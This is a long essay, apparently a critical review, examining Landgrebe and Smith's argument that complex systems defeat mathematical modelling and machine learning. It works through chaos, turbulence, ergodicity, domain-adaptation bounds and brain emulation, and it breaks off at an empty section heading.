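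Context dependence means the system's behaviour, and even its elements, change with its surroundings. A housefly gets around a garden well enough, for example, but flies erratically behind a window pane because it cannot adapt to that setting.

Chaos is the growth of small differences into large ones. If someone hangs one pendulum from the end of another and releases the pair twice from almost the same position, the two motions soon look nothing alike.

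In their October paper, Landgrebe and Smith give a shorter list that omits chaos, and they treat the lack of ergodicity as the formal core of the argument. Chaos still deserves attention because mathematicians understand it best of these properties and it is the easiest to test B2 against.

### A chaotic system with an exact model

Take a number x between 0 and 1, replace it with 4x(1 − x), and repeat. Starting from 0.3, this rule gives 0.84, then 0.5376, then roughly 0.9943 and 0.0225. A change of variable shows what is going on. Any x between 0 and 1 equals sin²θ for some angle θ, and then

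4x(1 − x) = 4 sin²θ cos²θ = sin²(2θ)

Each step doubles the angle, so it also doubles any error in the angle. An initial error of e grows to about 2ⁿe after n steps. If e is 10⁻¹⁰, the error after 33 steps is about 2³³ × 10⁻¹⁰ ≈ 0.86, which is most of the range of x, so the forecast is useless. Measuring the starting value a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only ten steps.

The long-run behaviour is another matter. For almost every starting value, the fraction of steps on which x lies below a number a settles down to

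(2/π) · arcsin √a

The sequence therefore spends about 20.5% of its time below 0.1, another 20.5% above 0.9, and only about 6.4% between 0.45 and 0.55. A few starting values are exceptions, such as 0.75, which the rule sends back to itself. Because the process is ergodic as well as chaotic, we can calculate how often x will fall in any given range, even though predicting its value after fifty steps requires a very precise starting value. One line of code runs the process on any computer. At ordinary precision, rounding errors make the computed values unreliable after about fifty steps, but a programmer can go further by carrying more digits.

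In a reply to their critics, Landgrebe and Smith stated that any one of the seven properties is enough to make a system complex, and that logic systems have none of them. By that rule this process is complex, yet its own equation models it exactly. So either B2 is false of some complex systems, or one property is not enough to make a system complex.

They could answer that a formula isn't a system, since they define systems as made up of physical elements. But their own example of the solar system raises the same problem. In 1989 the astronomer Jacques Laskar found that the motion of the inner planets is chaotic, with errors growing about tenfold every ten million years. An uncertainty of 15 metres in the Earth's position today would grow to 150 million kilometres, the distance to the Sun, after a hundred million years. Chaos prevents useful prediction only once the errors have grown too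 large for the purpose, and astronomers can still predict eclipses centuries ahead. Simon adds that NASA's DART mission hit an asteroid 160 metres across, seven million miles away, with a spacecraft travelling at 14,000 miles an hour.

Simon reads the argument more charitably and applies it only to systems with all seven properties, which he calls "fully complex". This avoids both counterexamples, but Landgrebe and Smith would then have to show that the seven together defeat modelling even though some of them don't on their own. B3 would also become harder to defend, because the brain would need to have all seven. Simon grants for the sake of argument that it does, but points out that researchers disagree about how chaotic a healthy brain is. Some think it operates near the boundary between order and chaos instead. There is no serious doubt that the brain is driven, changes its make-up and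 depends on context.

### Turbulence

Turbulence is the irregular swirling of a fluid in which large eddies break up into smaller ones. Astral Codex Ten calls it a favourite example among physicists and repeats the story that Werner Heisenberg planned to ask God about relativity and turbulence, and expected an answer only about relativity. It suits Landgrebe and Smith's argument because if mathematics can't model something as simple as water in a pipe, which doesn't learn or grow, then modelling the brain looks hopeless. Their book describes turbulence as one of the very simplest kinds of complex system and says that nobody can model it in a way that allows its flows to be computed.

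The difficulty isn't a lack of equations. Physicists have had the Navier–Stokes equations since the nineteenth century, and for a fluid of constant density they amount to Newton's second law applied to each small parcel of fluid:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −(1/ρ)∇p + ν∇²u + f, with ∇·u = 0

Here u is the velocity, p the pressure, ρ the density, ν the viscosity and f any outside force. The condition on the right means that the fluid doesn't compress. In the term (u·∇)u the flow carries its own motion along, which lets large eddies pass energy to small ones. No general formula solves these equations for turbulent flow, but a computer can solve them approximately on a grid fine enough to capture the smallest eddies. The number of grid points rises roughly as Re^(9/4), where the Reynolds number Re grows with the speed and size of the flow and shrinks with its viscosity. A tenfold increase in Re requires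 nearly 180 times as many points. A whole airliner would require far too many, so engineers average over the small eddies, estimate their effect and check the results in wind tunnels.

In 1941 the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov published two papers on turbulence. In his theory, the energy in eddies of wavenumber k (a large k means a small eddy) falls off as k^(−5/3) over a wide range of sizes. Measurements agree closely, though the theory is less accurate for rare, violent fluctuations. Landgrebe and Smith are too pessimistic in saying that the hopes these papers raised of a theory of turbulence were later abandoned. As with the chaotic sequence, people can predict some of the statistics far better than any particular swirl.

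Two proofs from 2026 might seem to change this. One of the Millennium Prize Problems asked whether a smooth three-dimensional flow that obeys the Navier–Stokes equations always stays smooth or can "blow up", with speeds becoming infinite after a finite time. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reported that OpenAI published a computer-checked proof in September that blow-up can happen under a smooth outside force. In November, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge made heavy use of AI to prove that it can happen with no outside force, a result Terence Tao (2026) discussed in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...*.

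These results give Landgrebe and Smith some support. Real water never moves infinitely fast, so the standard equations cannot describe a fluid exactly under all conditions. But blow-up in specially constructed flows is not evidence that the flow in an ordinary pipe blows up. The proofs don't change how much computation it takes to simulate turbulence or how accurate Kolmogorov's statistics are. They neither supply a general method for predicting turbulent flow nor rule one out. They did settle a question open since Jean Leray's work in the 1930s, which is some reason to be cautious about claiming that mathematicians will never solve a problem.

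Rapaport asks what turbulence has to do with cognition. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the blood vessels supplying the brain are full of turbulence, and that electric currents spread through the brain in a partly turbulent pattern. The claim about blood is mostly wrong. Flow in the brain's small vessels is slow and smooth, and turbulence occurs mainly in the largest arteries near the heart and where disease has narrowed a vessel. Some heart patients live with pumps that replace much of the natural pulse with a steady flow, and they still think and talk. The electrical comparison is more interesting, but Landgrebe and Smith would need to show that intelligence depends on the exact course of each fluctuation and not on its general character.

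### Two senses of "cannot"

Rapaport distinguishes two readings of B2. The "Epistemic Cannot" is the claim that no currently known mathematical method can model complex systems, and the "Logical Cannot" is the claim that no such method can exist. In his view, Landgrebe and Smith assert the Logical Cannot but give evidence only for the Epistemic Cannot.

Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, and his proof covers programs that nobody has thought of. The book contains no comparable proof about complex systems. It explains why each available kind of model falls short, but such a survey cannot cover methods that nobody has invented. Rapaport points out that it also omits some existing methods. The book says there are three types of Turing-computable logic, and he names three more, including relevance logic, which AI researchers at his and Smith's university had worked on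 for some forty years.

Landgrebe and Smith accept that mathematicians will discover new types of model. But they think modelling complex systems would take a far greater revolution, which they say leaders in the field, including Richard Feynman and Heisenberg, have ruled out. Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority. He says prehistoric hunter-gatherers could not have imagined calculus, yet their descendants invented it. He also quotes the textbook on complex systems that Landgrebe and Smith rely on most, by Stefan Thurner, Peter Klimek and Rudolf Hanel, who deny that such systems are incomprehensible and call them "algorithmic". Landgrebe and Smith answered that the word here refers to lawful processes in nature, not computer programs, and that people cannot work out the laws. That may be a fair reading of "algorithmic", but Thurner, Klimek and Hanel are still optimistic about understanding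 such systems.

The book contains one short argument meant as a general proof. Landgrebe and Smith argue that every computable model is a combination of a few basic functions, so it is always a model of a logic system, and that when it runs it becomes a process in a logic system, the computer. Simon objects that this confuses the model with the thing it models. A flat map can represent a mountain. He also mentions the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to how many of their neighbours are on. Its rules are short, but in general the only way to find out what a pattern will do is to run it. Landgrebe and Smith replied that a logic system can mimic some of the output of a complex system without being complex. This is true, but it doesn't save the proof, which was supposed to show that a program's output could never be close enough to the complex system's.

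A model of the chaotic sequence gets the long-run frequencies right even though its errors grow exponentially. This is a counterexample to the book's claim, quoted by Rapaport, that approximations must fail because their results "deviate exponentially from reality".

By October 2026, the claim had moved closer to the Epistemic Cannot. Landgrebe and Smith write that they do not regard the dynamics of a complex system as uncomputable once known, but that people cannot obtain the equations, parameters and initial conditions. They estimate that doing so for a brain would mean specifying the initial quantum state of about 10²⁶ interacting particles and of the surroundings with which they exchange energy. They are surely right that nobody will measure all that, but forecasters can predict the wind without tracking every molecule of the air. The hard question is how much of the detail an intelligent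 machine would need.

This also underlies Rapaport's complaint that "adequate" in the book really means "perfect". Landgrebe and Smith reject the charge. They counted 33 uses of "perfect" and related words in Rapaport's essay and said that the notion plays no role in their argument. In their view, mathematics can describe only regularities, and nobody knows how to emulate even a foraging parrot at any level of exactness. Their definition of an adequate model supports them, since it allows harmless errors. But Rapaport's reading also has support in the book. He quotes it as saying that "inexact predictions are insufficient" for an AGI that stands in for people at complex tasks in natural environments, and that self-driving cars need the reliability that mathematical proof provides. Human drivers aren't that reliable, and Rapaport suggests that the relevant test for a car is whether it has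 fewer serious accidents than people do.

Once we accept harmless errors in a model, showing that exact models are out of reach isn't enough to rule out machine general intelligence. Landgrebe and Smith need a reason to think that every model people could ever obtain will be too inaccurate for intelligence, and the fact that no one can emulate a parrot today doesn't provide one.

### Whether people cope with complex systems

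Simon reads the 2021 paper as arguing that the brain is not a computer, because people cope with some complex systems that have no adequate and synoptic model, while a computer could cope only by having such models. He thinks the argument depends on using "cope" in two different senses.

If coping means doing as well as someone who had adequate and synoptic models of the surrounding world, people don't cope. Nobody knows whether it will rain on their street at three in the afternoon a month from now, so they pack for both sun and rain. Most investors fail to beat the stock market, and even the winners of elections are generally improvising. If coping means whatever people manage to do with rules of thumb, habit and some luck, there is no reason to suppose that it takes such models, and a computer with imperfect ones might do just as well. Simon remarks in his earlier review on Philosophie.ch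 that computer models, for all their faults, are arguably the best means people have of coping with hurricanes.

Landgrebe and Smith replied that their book contains no such argument. They agreed that the argument was flawed and looked forward to seeing Simon fix it, preferably by giving up the idea that the brain is a computer. They also called the argument's first premise false, presumably by mistake, since it is a weaker version of their own B2. They objected to Simon's remark that people cope with the systems in their "environmental niche", saying that humans have no niche because they can apply their intelligence to any subject at any time or place.

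Leaving the argument out of the book does not remove the dilemma, because Landgrebe and Smith certainly do require machines to cope with complex systems. In the 2021 paper, they say that every artificial agent will have to cope with surroundings that complex systems generate, and that nobody can model how these systems interact. Their example is a self-driving car that meets a low-flying flock of birds just as a child runs into the road after a ball. In October they again described intelligence as the brain's ability to respond adequately, without preparation, to processes that mathematics cannot model. But a human driver copes by braking, without an adequate and synoptic model of the birds and the child. On their definition, AGI only has to cope about as well as she does.

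They might say that people manage without models because their brains and bodies are directly coupled to their surroundings. Philosophers who hold this view often point to the Watt governor, a pair of spinning weights that swing outwards as a steam engine speeds up and so close its valve. It keeps the speed steady without calculating anything. Simon notes that the governor is a reliable, engineered device, and so counts as a logic system. Engineers have been building this kind of coupling since the eighteenth century, so if it explains how people manage, machines can have it too.

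### What weather forecasts show

The weather is a fairer test of B2 than a one-line equation, because it is driven, turbulent and chaotic, and Landgrebe and Smith include it among their complex systems. They say that forecasts "are never accurate over longer periods". This is true of day-by-day forecasts over long enough periods, and meteorologists usually put the limit at about two weeks.

Within that limit, programs that learn from past weather now forecast very well. Google DeepMind's GenCast, which Ilan Price and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, was trained on four decades of weather records and forecasts up to 15 days ahead. On data from 2019, which was not in its training data, it outperformed the leading physics-based system, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, on 97.2% of 1,320 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time. In February 2025 the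 European centre began running its own learned model alongside its physics-based one, and reported improvements of up to 20% on some measures.

Learned models have been tested in real time on hurricanes, Simon's example. In the 2025 Atlantic season, the Google DeepMind model's five-day forecasts missed a storm's position by 165 nautical miles on average, compared with 360 for the main American physics-based model, according to a preliminary tally by Brian McNoldy of the University of Miami. In December 2025 the American weather agency, NOAA, put its own learned models into service. It reported that one, which produces a range of possible forecasts, stayed useful for 18 to 24 hours longer than its physics-based counterpart. Another predicted the tracks of tropical storms better but their intensity less well.

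In 2025, Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim took GraphCast, an older DeepMind model, and adjusted the starting data for its 2020 forecasts until the forecasts matched the weather that followed as closely as possible. The average error at ten days fell by 86%, and the forecasts kept some skill beyond thirty days. Nobody could have issued these forecasts at the time, because the adjustments used hindsight. The adjustments may also have compensated for faults in the model. Still, much of the error in ordinary forecasts seems to come from imprecise knowledge of the current weather rather than from the lack of a workable model.

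B2 is therefore too strong if it means that no complex system has a model adequate for any serious purpose. A forecast that is accurate for five days is adequate for ordering an evacuation, and nobody has shown that an intelligent machine would need to predict a brain, or the people around it, further ahead than people can. Landgrebe and Smith can fairly reply that a mind is harder to model than the weather. Meteorologists know the main physical laws, have decades of detailed measurements, and can describe the air next year with the same few variables they use now, such as temperature, pressure and humidity. A conversation or a career, however, can take a turn with no recorded precedent.

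## Why learning from past data is said to fail in a changing world

If a network can learn a model from examples, nobody has to write down the equations of a conversation or a career. In their October paper, Landgrebe and Smith argue that this approach also fails, because complex systems keep producing situations that no past data could have represented. The formal part of their argument rests on ergodicity, a concept from nineteenth-century physics.

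### Ergodicity and risk

There are two ways to average a process that involves chance. The time average follows a single run for a long time, while the ensemble average compares many runs at the same moment. A process is ergodic if the two agree. Let T be the rule that moves a system one step forward, and q any quantity that someone could measure. In 1931 George Birkhoff proved that, for an ergodic system and almost any starting state x,

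(1/n) · [q(x) + q(Tx) + … + q(Tⁿ⁻¹x)] → E[q] as n grows

where E[q] is the average of q over all possible states, weighted by their probabilities. An ergodic system has no separate regions in which a run could get trapped, so one long run eventually samples everything. Landgrebe and Smith's everyday example is a bottle of water at rest. Over time, every molecule is equally likely to be anywhere in the bottle. If someone heats or shakes it, they say, the motion is no longer ergodic.

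In machine learning, the average that matters is the average error. Training lowers the empirical risk, the average loss on the training examples. Engineers care more about the true risk, the average loss over the whole distribution D that the examples came from:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], for (x, y) drawn from D

Suppose a spam filter misclassifies 3% of 10,000 randomly chosen emails that were not used to train it. Its true error rate on such emails very probably lies between 2.6% and 3.4%. But if spammers change tactics next year, the emails will come from a different distribution, and the old test will no longer guarantee anything about the filter's error rate.

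Landgrebe and Smith argue that the data an AGI receives in use would always include something outside its training distribution, because people and their surroundings are complex and non-ergodic. They write this as D₁ ∪ D₀ ≠ D₀, where D₀ is the training distribution and D₁ is the distribution in use. On their view, a high benchmark score shows only a low empirical risk on one fixed distribution, even if no test questions have leaked into the training data.

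### A gamble that ruins almost everyone

To show how the two averages can differ, Landgrebe and Smith borrow a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. A player tosses a fair coin again and again. Heads multiplies her wealth by 1.5, and tails multiplies it by 0.6. The expected factor per round is

½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05

so the average wealth of a large crowd of players grows by 5% a round. A single player who keeps going gets about as many heads as tails, and her typical factor per round is

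√(1.5 × 0.6) = √0.9 ≈ 0.949

which is a loss of about 5%. *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* notes that the probability of ending up with this rate of loss approaches one as the game goes on.

After 100 rounds, the mean is 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 131 times the stake. The median is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005 times the stake. Only about 14% of players are ahead at all, since that takes at least 56 heads, and about 1% have as much as the mean. As *Cooperation in a non-Ergodic World on a Network* (2024) explains, a few players with enormous fortunes pull the average up while almost everyone else has next to nothing. (Some economists reject Peters's wider claims about their subject, as the Tinbergen Institute's *Views of fellows Peter Wakker and Tong Wang on the ergodicity problem* (2020) reports, but the arithmetic is sound.)

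Wealth in this game is non-ergodic, but a one-line mathematical model describes the game completely. *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (Peters and Gell-Mann, 2014) shows how to recover an ergodic quantity from it by taking logarithms. Each toss adds either 0.405 or −0.511 to the logarithm of wealth, independently of all earlier tosses. These changes average −0.053 a round, both for a single player over a long time and across a crowd in a single round. A program that watched one player for a few hundred rounds couldn't predict the next toss, just as nobody can with an ordinary coin, but it could read off the two multipliers, estimate the odds closely, and work out how likely any level of wealth is a thousand rounds later.

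Landgrebe and Smith warn that the example does not carry over to real complex systems, and that nobody should conclude from it that non-ergodic phenomena are regular, in the sense of having recurrent patterns. The warning is fair, but if the gamble is easy to learn because it has a recurrent pattern, then what makes a process hard to learn is the absence of such patterns, and a non-ergodic process can still have them.

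### Non-ergodicity, change and novelty

The argument treats non-ergodicity, a changing distribution and novelty as though they came to the same thing. Simple examples pull them apart.

Suppose half the coins in a bag land heads 80% of the time and the other half 20%, and someone draws one coin and tosses it forever. The average over all possible runs is 50% heads, but no single run settles there, so the process is not ergodic. The coin's bias never changes, though, and a few dozen tosses are usually enough to tell which kind it is. *Predictive PAC Learning and Process Decompositions* (2013) makes the general point that a learner only needs to know about the component it is "stuck" in, not the average over all of them. *Learning the ergodic decomposition* (2014) proves a related result for every stationary process, one whose statistics stay the same over time. Roughly, someone who learns from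 past outcomes will eventually predict the near future, in most periods, almost as well as if she had known the long-run frequencies from the start.

A changing distribution is harder to learn from, but some changes have a pattern. Suppose a green light means "go" on odd days and "stop" on even days. A program that ignores the date will be right about half the time however much data it gets, while one that takes the date as an input will soon make no mistakes. *Prospective Learning* (De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues, 2024) develops this idea into a theory. It shows that ordinary training, which minimises empirical risk without regard to time, can fail when the distribution changes. Under certain assumptions about the process, a version that includes time converges to the lowest error that any predictor could achieve. *Prospective Learning in Retrospect* (2025) extends the approach to foraging,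 with preliminary results that are competitive with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. These methods don't help if the changes follow no pattern that a program could learn.

Finally, a problem can be new even when the world hasn't changed. There are about 8 × 10¹⁹ pairs of ten-digit numbers, so two picked at random have almost certainly never been added before. They still come from the same distribution as earlier pairs, and anyone who has learned to add can find their sum.

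The formula D₁ ∪ D₀ ≠ D₀ describes a stronger kind of novelty, in which cases arise that the training distribution could not have produced. Non-ergodicity doesn't imply this, as the bag of coins shows. Historical examples would give Landgrebe and Smith better support. No email written in 1985 could have prepared a program for a message about a cryptocurrency scam. Such cases do arise, and the question is then how much of the old knowledge still applies.

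### What a missing guarantee means

Learning theorists have studied this problem under the name of domain adaptation. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, use the example of a spam filter that learns from one group of users (the source) and then has to serve a new user (the target). For a filter h from a class H of possible filters, they prove that

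target error(h) ≤ source error(h) + ½d + λ

leaving aside a small correction for finite samples. To find d, take any two filters in H and compare how often they disagree on source emails with how often they disagree on target emails. The largest such gap, over all pairs, is ½d. The constant λ is the combined error, on source and target together, of the single filter in H that does best on both.

The proof is short. Let h* be that best filter. On the target, h's error rate is at most h*'s error rate plus the rate at which the two disagree. Their disagreement rate on the target is at most ½d higher than on the source. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their error rates. Combining these three inequalities gives the bound.

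If the source error is 3%, ½d is 4% and λ is 2%, the filter's error rate for the new user will be at most 9%. If ½d is 60% instead, the bound is 65%, which is useless as a guarantee, but the filter may still work very well. An upper bound on error can show that a system will succeed, but not that it will fail. Landgrebe and Smith are therefore right that low empirical risk provides no guarantee under a changed distribution, but it doesn't follow that the system will perform badly.

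They can answer that nobody could ever bound the divergence for an AGI. Engineers estimate d by training a program to tell source data from target data. This requires no labels, but it requires a sample of the target data, and nobody has data from the next decade. Research since 2010 has not removed the difficulty. *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?* (2026) derives a newer bound that still contains a term for the distance between source and target.

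Learning can also fail because λ is large. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, imagine evenly spaced points along a line, where the right answer is "no" at every odd-numbered point and "yes" at every even-numbered one. All the training examples are odd and all the test cases are even. The learner may use only rules that answer "yes" up to some cut-off and "no" beyond it. Such rules can barely separate the two sets of points, so d is tiny. Yet the rule that fits the training data answers "no" everywhere and fails on almost every test case. No single cut-off works for both sets, so λ is large. More generally, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee success without labelled target examples unless the two domains are similar and some available rule works in both.

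*Euclid's Gift* (2025) uses the bound to defend training models that handle both images and text on geometry problems, as a substitute for the spatial tasks they are meant for. The derivation drops λ on the expectation that, as models improve, one of them will have negligible error on both kinds of task. That expectation is reasonable for geometry and spatial judgement, but Landgrebe and Smith deny that it holds for human life as a whole.

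The underlying problem is that no mathematics can guarantee, from past data alone, that a learner will still do well when the world changes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) shows that if two target problems fit the same source data but have different right answers, no learner that sees only the source can guarantee a low error on both. The no-free-lunch theorem is a related result about averages over all possible problems. In practice people accept the risk. Google DeepMind had no proof that the weather of 2019 would resemble that of earlier decades closely enough for GenCast, but GenCast forecast it very well. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues themselves remark that adaptation clearly works in practice, for animals and humans as well as machines.

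Near the end of the October paper, Landgrebe and Smith ask whether learning systems can acquire models that stay reliable while the data distribution keeps shifting. They "remain confident" that the answer is no. They may be right, but learning theory doesn't settle the question.

### What a neural network can represent

Defenders of neural networks sometimes reply with the universal approximation theorem, which George Cybenko and, independently, Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White proved in versions published in 1989. It concerns networks with a single hidden layer, a row of simple units between input and output. Such a network computes

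g(x) = C · σ(Ax + b)

Here A and b weight and shift the inputs, σ transforms each result nonlinearly, and C combines the results into an output. If σ is continuous and isn't a polynomial, then for any continuous function f on a compact (closed and bounded) domain and any tolerance ε > 0, some network of this form stays within ε of f everywhere on the domain.

The single-input case shows why. If σ is a steep S-shaped curve, the difference between two units that switch on at slightly different points is a narrow block. Enough blocks of the right heights, placed side by side like a bar chart, can approximate any continuous curve. But the number of units can be enormous. At a hundred blocks per input, a function of ten inputs would need 100¹⁰ blocks if built this way.

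Landgrebe and Smith accept the theorem but argue that it is limited in three ways. It does not show whether training on finite data will find the right parameters. It covers only fixed functions on compact domains, whereas complex systems have open and shifting domains. It also assumes that there is a stable function to approximate, which they think non-ergodicity puts in doubt.

The worry about domains is weaker than it looks. A language model with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum prompt length has a very large but finite set of possible inputs, and that set stays the same whatever happens in the world. A new kind of event may give the model an input it hasn't seen before, but that input was already in the set. Much the same is true of a camera with a fixed number of pixels.

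On stability, a function can stay fixed while the world changes if its input includes enough of the history. The right answer to "Who is the prime minister?" changes over time, but the right answer given today's date and this morning's news does not. Where several replies would be sensible, the function can assign a probability to each. Landgrebe and Smith are right about training, because the theorem shows that suitable parameters exist but gives no reason to think anyone will find them.

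### More conversations than stars

Conversation is Landgrebe and Smith's favourite example of a process they think machines can't learn from data. They described three hurdles in their 2019 paper: dialogue doesn't meet the conditions of any known type of mathematical model; its variety is inexhaustible, so no training set could be large enough; and much of what matters in it is never said aloud.

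The first hurdle is memory. Many standard models of processes in time assume the Markov property, which means that the next step depends only on the present one, but conversations lack this property. In Landgrebe and Smith's example, Mary says something in the seventh round that Jack can understand only by going back to the third. Her remark also reminds him of an experience she knows nothing about, and his reply surprises her. Landgrebe and Smith call such replies "erratic" and compare them to radioactive decay.

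Current language models condition each word on thousands of earlier ones, so they can handle a reference back to the third round. The data don't include Jack's private memory, but Mary lacks it too. She copes without predicting his reply, by listening to it and perhaps asking what he means. A machine in her place would need to respond sensibly to what Jack has said, which doesn't require a model of his whole past. A machine in Jack's place would be worse off, because it would have no life experience to draw on.

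The argument about variety rests on the number of possible conversations. Landgrebe and Smith have since written that after a few exchanges there are more possible conversations than stars in the galaxy, and after a few more, than stars in the universe. If there are a thousand sensible things to say at each turn, four turns allow 10¹² conversations, more than the number of stars in the Milky Way, and nine turns allow 10²⁷. No collection of recorded dialogue could cover more than a tiny fraction of these.

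The numbers are right, but a huge number of possibilities doesn't by itself prevent a machine from learning. Go has about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe, and Landgrebe and Smith agree that AlphaGo plays it better than any human. They can reply that AlphaGo could practise against itself because Go has fixed rules and a score that a computer can work out, while conversation has neither. That is a serious difference, but it doesn't depend on how many conversations are possible.

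### New combinations and learning from a prompt

Even a tiny sample can be enough if the learner picks up parts that it can recombine. In October, Landgrebe and Smith predicted that machines will fail on any sequence of tokens (words or word fragments) that was not in their training data. Taken literally, this is already false, because machines can answer prompts of a few paragraphs, and almost every such prompt is a sequence that nobody has written before. The interesting cases are new sequences that require a new combination of skills.

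The evidence from 2025 is mixed. Chengshuai Zhao and colleagues, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, trained very small language models from scratch to transform strings of letters, for instance by moving each letter along the alphabet or rotating the order. The models did extremely well on combinations they had practised but nearly always failed on new ones. Lifan Yuan and colleagues, in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, got a different result with a larger model. They taught it a set of string operations one by one, then rewarded it for solving problems that combined two of them. The model went on to solve some problems that combined three or more, and the skill helped it with an unrelated number puzzle. Training it to imitate correct solutions instead didn't produce these results. Whether a network learns to recombine operations therefore seems to depend a good deal on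 its size and training, which is hard to reconcile with a mathematical barrier.

Some kinds of novelty are harder for models than others. Yiyou Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *OMEGA* that extra training on mathematics problems made models better at harder versions of the same problems. It helped much less when a problem combined separate skills, and hardly at all when the problem called for an unfamiliar strategy. These results fit Landgrebe and Smith's view fairly well. But the models were modest, and the blow-up proofs that AI systems helped to find in 2026 were in no training set, even if they drew on earlier ideas.

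Language models can also learn after training, from material in the prompt. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Core Francisco Park and colleagues (2025) placed everyday words on a small grid so that neighbouring words were unrelated in meaning. They then showed a model a long random walk between neighbouring words. The model's parameters did not change, but as the walk went on, it predicted correct neighbours more often, and its internal representations of the words came to resemble the grid. Because the layout was arbitrary, the model must have learned it from the prompt.

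This complicates the comparison of D₁ with D₀. A model that learns from its prompt doesn't need to have been trained on a situation to handle it, provided it has learned how to learn about situations of that kind. A sceptic may object that the same problem applies to the ability to learn from prompts, since training produced that too. Some situations will no doubt defeat that ability, but an AGI needs to handle novelty only about as well as people do.

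### Whether people escape the argument

People also learn from a finite past. Nobody hears more than a few billion words in a lifetime, a negligible share of what could be said, and nobody has data from the future. If two possible futures fit everything that has happened so far, neither a person nor a machine can guarantee predictions that are right in both.

Landgrebe and Smith reply that people, unlike machines, can respond well to the unexpected without preparation. They explained this more fully in 2019, saying that people interpret what they hear in the light of their own intentions and draw on a lifetime of bodily experience and on capacities that evolved over millions of years. In October they added practical intelligence, which works unconsciously and for which, they say, no training data could ever exist.

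This may be true, and it would explain why people are often good at handling surprises. But a lifetime of experience is past data, and so, in a sense, is what evolution has built into the brain, and both can fail when the world changes. In the 2019 paper, Landgrebe and Smith observe that mathematical models of financial markets break down whenever collective decisions depart from the trend. Human traders also lose fortunes at such moments.

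If the lack of a guarantee ruled out intelligence, it would rule out human intelligence too. To exempt people from the argument, Landgrebe and Smith must show that brains deal with novelty in a way no computer could match, and they cannot show that from the statistics of learning.

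## Whether a machine must copy the brain to be intelligent

If brains do have some special way of handling novelty, a machine might need to work like a brain to match them. Premise A2 is the stronger claim that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software. According to premise B1, such emulation requires a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour. Without B1, engineers might be able to emulate a brain whose behaviour they cannot predict.

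### What a brain does and how it does it

Two programs can alphabetize a list of names by different methods. One repeatedly picks out whichever remaining name comes first in the alphabet, while the other splits the list in half, sorts each half and merges them. In Rapaport's terms, each program simulates the other because it produces the same output from the same input, but neither emulates the other, which would require following the same steps and perhaps storing the information in the same form. He treats simulation and emulation as ends of a spectrum, since systems can match in outline but differ in detail.

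Landgrebe and Smith define emulation as imitating the behaviour of one entity using another. Rapaport thinks this is close to his own notion of emulation, but the definition covers only behaviour, so it fits simulation at least as well.

The ambiguity matters for A2. If emulating people means doing what they can do, A2 is close to a truism, but the brain's complexity becomes much less relevant, because a machine might get the same results by a simpler process. If it means reproducing the brain's inner workings, the complexity matters a great deal, but A2 becomes a bold claim that needs an argument. Rapaport notices that the book moves from "brain" to "neurocognitive system" to "intelligence" as though they were the same. He recalls McCarthy saying, "I don't care about biology. I care about intelligence." Whether intelligence requires anything like a brain is one of the questions AI research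 is meant to answer.

In October, Landgrebe and Smith argued that the whole system matters because intoxication and neurological or psychiatric illness impair how the brain functions, even though they disturb only some of its processes. This is good evidence that a brain needs its parts, but it doesn't show that a machine would need the same parts to be intelligent, just as a petrol car stops when its fuel line is blocked but an electric car runs without one.

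In an earlier reply to critics, they argued that any device, even one nobody has yet invented, would be a logic system and so could not run the processes of a complex system. This argument supports their conclusion only if intelligence requires such processes, which is the point in dispute.

### One hurricane and hurricanes in general

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), who hope to emulate brains, give a better reason for copying them. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, they imagine a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model might imitate her style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary doesn't mention, it would probably make one up. An emulation of her brain would recall the memory or report that there was none. A diary contains far too little information to determine the state of its writer's brain. An imitation of behaviour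 may therefore fail outside the examples it was trained on, while a copy of the underlying mechanism should keep working.

The example is about reproducing a particular woman, though, which AGI doesn't require. In his review of the book, Simon distinguishes replicating a specific system from producing a new system of the same kind. Forecasters may never be able to predict, to the minute and the square mile, where a hurricane now at sea will come ashore, but they can still build a model that produces storms with the winds, sizes and life cycles typical of hurricanes. Insurers already use thousands of these fictitious storms to estimate their risks.

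Simon argues that even if brains are complex and nobody can model complex systems adequately, it follows only that nobody can replicate a particular brain. That would be a problem for people who hope to survive as software, although he points out that they might not need an exact copy, since people remain themselves as they change over the years. An AGI needs only human-level intelligence. Rapaport, crediting his colleague Stuart C. Shapiro, similarly argues that human intelligence covers a range, that there is no generic human brain, and that a machine needs only to get within the range.

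Landgrebe and Smith sometimes seem to have the harder project in mind. Rapaport quotes them asking which cells and molecules produce a certain memory, and saying that understanding how the mind relates to the body would require studying individual people, not just general types. Those are reasonable demands on a theory of somebody's mind, but an employer who wants a competent translator doesn't need a theory of any existing translator's memories.

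Simon admits that nobody has shown that a machine of the right kind is possible. Landgrebe and Smith could also retreat to the claim that such a machine would have to be as complex as a brain. Simon doubts this, and adds that digital systems can be complex too. For example, a neural network's parameters keep changing during training, and the process can get stuck in one region of the possible values, which makes it non-ergodic. Landgrebe and Smith would still call the network a logic system because it runs on a computer.

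### Building things without a theory of them

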